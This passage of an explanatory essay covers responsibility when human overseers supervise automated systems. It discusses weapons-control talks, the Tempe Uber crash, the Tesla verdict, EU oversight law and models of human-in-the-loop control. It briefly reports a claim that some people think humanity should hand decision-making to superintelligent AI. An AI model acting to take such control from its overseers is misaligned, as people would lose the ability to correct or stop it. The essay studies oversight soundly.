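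Advice alone may also weaken people's sense of responsibility, as Schelble and colleagues found in a 2026 study. In the triage experiment, advice didn't significantly reduce the moral load, but feeling burdened by a choice isn't the same as feeling responsible for it. Feeling less responsible doesn't make people less responsible, but it matters for tracing, because a person who thinks the machine made the decision may not expect to answer for it, and so may not take care to prevent harm.

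### Human control of weapons

Governments have struggled to agree on what control over weapons means. The US Defense Department's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target. Davidovic describes how the commander of a warship with the Aegis defence system chooses in advance how independently the system may respond to different threats. A commander who does this carefully may exercise more judgement than a sailor who has three seconds to press a button.

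The word "appropriate" can cover good planning or very little. "Meaningful" isn't much more precise, but it suggests a minimum that a token approval wouldn't meet.

Diplomats have argued over similar phrases at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. A draft text from December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 this had become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier version, according to a UN transcript, but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people would exercise the control. In another UN transcript, Türkiye said the words shouldn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

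There was more agreement that responsibility must stay with people. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording under which responsibility cannot pass to machines, but added that this means little without meaningful control. The concern is justified, because a treaty can make an officer responsible without giving them the time or knowledge to prevent harm.

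On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks on killer robots agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

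The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's report of November 2026, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

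Even a written promise to keep people "involved" would be weak, because it would cover an analyst approving a target every 20 seconds as well as a commander who had tested a weapon for months and limited it to a stretch of empty sea.

### The public dispute of 2026

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force should stay under human oversight, according to the Catholic World News article *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. He also said that many of the right ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

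His warning about legal personhood fits Sparrow's argument. If a court could convict the aircraft, the people who built and sent it might escape responsibility, and punishing the aircraft would achieve nothing. But "oversight" could mean different arrangements, so it's unclear from the speech as reported whether a person must approve each decision.

In November, leaders of AI companies disagreed about a larger transfer of power to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

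Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it govern society is different from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The three companies compete with one another, which is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits.

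Amodei's distinction is useful. A driverless taxi makes life-and-death decisions every day, but elected officials can decide where it may drive, and a regulator can suspend the whole fleet. If an AI set the traffic laws and also decided whether to suspend the fleet, no person would have that control. Cases in between are harder. An AI that drafts safety rules for a regulator is completing a task, but it has begun to govern if officials always adopt its drafts because they can no longer judge them.

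## Who is held responsible when a supervised system fails

Prosecutors, juries and lawmakers decide who is held responsible for a machine's decision, whatever the moral arguments about who should be. In one of the best-documented cases, the only person convicted was the one sitting behind the wheel.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table covers the six seconds before the crash. It comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

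| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", soon with a predicted path along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "unknown", and the software plans to steer around her |
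| 1.2 | The software detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to look out for them.

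The engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the driver took over, but the software gave the driver no signal that the delay had begun. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, the software would only slow it gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

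The speeds in the report imply that Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead of the car when the delay began and less than four metres ahead when it ended. The car needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking. An immediate response might just have stopped the car in time, if the brakes had acted at once, and would at least have reduced the impact speed.

#### What the driver was doing

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

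The backup driver's video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers disputed this, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

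Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, stress that the alarm left Vasquez only 0.2 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

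#### What Uber had removed

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other took notes on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking easier. The driver now had to take notes as well as watch the road, with no colleague to notice if she stopped watching.

The car was a modified Volvo with Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber's design switched this off whenever the car drove itself, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when a British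 research centre tested the standard car on a track, the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company knew that some drivers used their phones, because it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

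When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. Some of these changes took engineering work, but Uber could have kept the second person all along.

### How the cases ended

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

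The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She sent the case back for further review of what the driver would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that it was only a matter of time before something like this happened.

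*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Chiodo and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez and that the law didn't hold Uber accountable in any way. But a settlement isn't a finding of fault, so it left open how much of the blame was Uber's.

### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this as a metaphor for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. Elish focuses mainly on how the public and the press assign blame, though she thinks their views can influence official reports and the law.

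One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor had too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and nothing there showed that somebody had left a valve closed two days earlier. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Newspapers still blamed human error. A presidential commission described the wider problems, but it too concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

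In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

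Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because its software wrongly indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose. The technicians could not have known, and people blamed the manufacturer. The accidents also became public only after months of investigation. In Tempe, video of Vasquez looking down was on television within days, and the police chief told a reporter early on that Uber would probably not be at fault. The first official account of the software failures came two months after the crash.

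Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal. If she was watching television, her inattention also differed from a lapse late in a long watch, because the stream had started before the car reached a public road.

But Uber had more control over the risk than Vasquez did. She could prevent a crash only on her own trips, while Uber decided how many people and which safety systems every test car had. It employed 254 drivers in Tempe for a task that the NTSB says people do very poorly, so it should have expected some of them to stop watching. Vasquez may have deserved her conviction, but it is hard to defend prosecuting only her.

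### A jury that divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving McGee with the other 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla must pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensation. Tesla alone owes the punitive damages, which courts use to punish and deter.

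The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July, several outside groups filed arguments in Tesla's favor, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally supports business. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending after these filings.

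Both crashes involved a driver who had looked away from the road, but the companies fared very differently. One reason is that a criminal court must convict or acquit each defendant, while a jury in a civil case can divide the fault. Dividing fault suits accidents in which a person and a company each controlled part of the risk, and it lets a jury blame the driver heavily without excusing the company.

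The percentages are imprecise, and another jury might have chosen 20% or 50%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects that the verdict would create a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. That objection is fair if nobody could have known that such features were needed, but weaker if a company already knew that drivers were misusing its system, because an industry's usual practice may itself be careless.

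Drivers of partly automated cars can also face criminal charges. In 2022, prosecutors in California charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. According to NHPR, this appears to be the first such felony case in the United States.

### What European law requires of overseers and their employers

The EU's AI Act tries to settle some of these duties before anyone gets hurt. It applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and many medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

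- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exceptions for police and border authorities.

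The duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias is the weakest item. A company could technically comply by showing them a short training video, but the heart-sound trial and similar experiments give little reason to think that people who know about the bias will notice a machine's mistakes.

Article 26 requires deployers, the companies and public bodies that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they find a serious risk. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They are aimed at the developer or deployer rather than the employee who misses an error.

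Cars mostly come under separate European rules, but the Tempe crash shows why the word "support" matters. Vasquez had three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times and had full authority to brake, but she had no second person beside her and no supervisor checking whether she was watching the road.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, so hospitals have longer to prepare than banks.

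McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody tells companies how to provide this oversight or who should do it. She writes that some companies hire back laid-off senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may well have the competence and training that Article 26 requires, but it is less clear that someone who can easily be replaced has the authority to stop a system the company has paid for.

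#### When a signature doesn't count

Article 22 of the GDPR already limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. There are exceptions, for example if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Under official EU guidance from 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign every decision. If the employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

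SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that human involvement in Uber's decisions to block some drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic.

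So a token approver may not protect the company. But these rulings concern the rights of the person refused a loan or locked out of an account, and they don't settle whether the token approver is also to blame.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can make things worse. He examined 41 of them and found that they depend on abilities people mostly don't have, such as judging how accurate an algorithm is and overriding it in the right cases.

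A promise of human oversight can make a flawed system acceptable and also provide someone to blame when it fails. Suppose a welfare office wants to use fraud-detection software that critics say wrongly accuses too many people. The office satisfies the critics by promising that a caseworker will review every accusation, and it starts using the software. If the caseworker can't tell the false accusations from the true ones, the review hardly protects anyone. But when a family wrongly loses its benefits, the office can say that the caseworker approved the decision.

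Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government body would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and approve or reject it.

The welfare office could test its caseworkers by planting 50 false accusations among real ones. If the caseworkers rejected only seven of the false ones, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the office could not honestly call their review a safeguard. It would have to improve the software, change the review or give up the plan.

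This demand is sensible, but a test before launch can't show how carefully people will check after a year of routine work, so the office would need to repeat it. The rule could also favour bad existing methods. If caseworkers without software accuse even more innocent families, and nobody has to prove that those caseworkers are reliable, a long approval process for the software could harm the people it is meant to protect.

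#### Appeal and correction

Defenders of human oversight can reply that, besides checking every decision in advance, a person can hear an appeal and correct a mistake afterwards.

Appeals avoid much of the problem with rare errors. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A caseworker who reviews them all and catches 14% of the errors corrects 14. Now suppose that only people who object get a review, and that 60 of the 100 wronged people object along with 140 others. Nearly a third of the cases under review are now wrong, and each person can explain what the software missed. If the reviewer recognises 70% of the errors, 42 people get their benefits back. (All these figures are invented.)

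The other 40 wronged people get nothing because they never objected, and they may have the least time or knowledge of the system. An appeal also comes too late for a pedestrian or soldier who has been killed. The reply is a good reason to keep people available to correct decisions about loans, benefits and parole, but it doesn't justify a rule that relies on a caseworker to find errors among thousands of routine approvals.

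Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, agrees that human oversight is important but unreliable, and proposes improving the overseer's relationships with other people. Professionals learn to judge hard cases partly by arguing with colleagues, and a confident answer from an AI may stop them from asking those colleagues. They also need contact with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. Banks doesn't test this theory, but it fits the Tempe crash, where the second person in the car would have watched the road and reminded the operator to watch it too.

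### Three arrangements and what each person can answer for

The phrase "human in the loop" covers jobs with very different amounts of control. Chiodo and colleagues classify these jobs using the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, in this case a person, and continue with the answer.

A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. If the program would produce the same output whatever the person replied, the question is just for show. The person may always be able to stop the program, but stopping doesn't count as a result. The number of real questions then gives three arrangements:

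- **Trivial monitoring** has no real questions. The person can stop the system but can't otherwise change what it produces.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one. The machine does its work and asks the person, whose answer is the final output.
- **Involved interaction** has more than one, and there may be no limit set in advance. The machine and the person take turns, and each answer affects what happens next.

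A route planner can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver step by step. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between more than a million routes (2²⁰), too many for anyone to compare in a list.

Under this classification, an official who can only approve or reject a machine's single proposal is a trivial monitor, even though nothing happens without the official's consent. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to refuse is still a crucial safeguard. They also class Vasquez as a trivial monitor, which is less convincing, because she could steer around Herzberg as well as stop the car.

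#### The trade-off between explanation and blame

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because a person who answers questions along the way can see more of how the machine reaches its result. They suggest it could have helped in the SCHUFA case. The bank formally made the final decision, but staff who mostly followed the score were close to trivial monitors. If the system had asked them about particular facts, they might have relied on the score less.

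The drawback of closer interaction between a person and an AI is that responsibility becomes harder to assign. If a doctor chooses one of three diagnoses that an AI suggests, a wrong choice is easy to trace. If the doctor and the AI exchange 30 questions and answers, even a complete record may not be enough to identify which step caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

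Investigators could rerun the program with one of the doctor's answers changed and see whether the diagnosis changed too. This would work well for a mistake near the end, but less well for an early answer, since the doctor might have replied differently to everything that followed.

#### What each person can fairly bear

A person can be blamed for a failure only if they had control and knowledge, so how much blame is justified differs across the three arrangements. The table gives a rough guide for a person who had proper training and enough time.

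| Arrangement | The person can fairly answer for | The company still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Failing to stop a danger that an attentive person would have noticed | The output itself, and relying on a task that people do badly |
| Endpoint action | The final choice, given the information shown | Missing or misleading information, and too little time |
| Involved interaction | Careless or dishonest answers, and a share of the result | The machine's part, and the way the two worked together |

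Vasquez could fairly bear the responsibility in the first row, since an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. This did not mean that Uber bore no responsibility.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that no individual should carry all the liability in any of the three arrangements, unless that person was malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they say, designers should have built in protection against such behaviour.

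For involved interaction, they suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Some workers had breathed asbestos fibres at several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, but nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. If a worker had spent ten years with one employer and five with each of two others, under similar conditions, the employers' shares would be 50%, 25% and 25%.

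There is no equally simple measure of how much a doctor, a hospital and a developer each contributed to a wrong diagnosis. Counting their decisions would not work, because one bad decision can matter more than 29 good ones. The asbestos rule also left victims without full compensation if one of the employers had gone out of business. Parliament changed it for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible employer and the employers would divide the cost among themselves. Under a similar rule for AI, an injured patient would not have to separate the doctor's answers from the machine's. The rule would have to apply only to hospitals and companies, or the patient's lawyers could still claim the full amount from the doctor.
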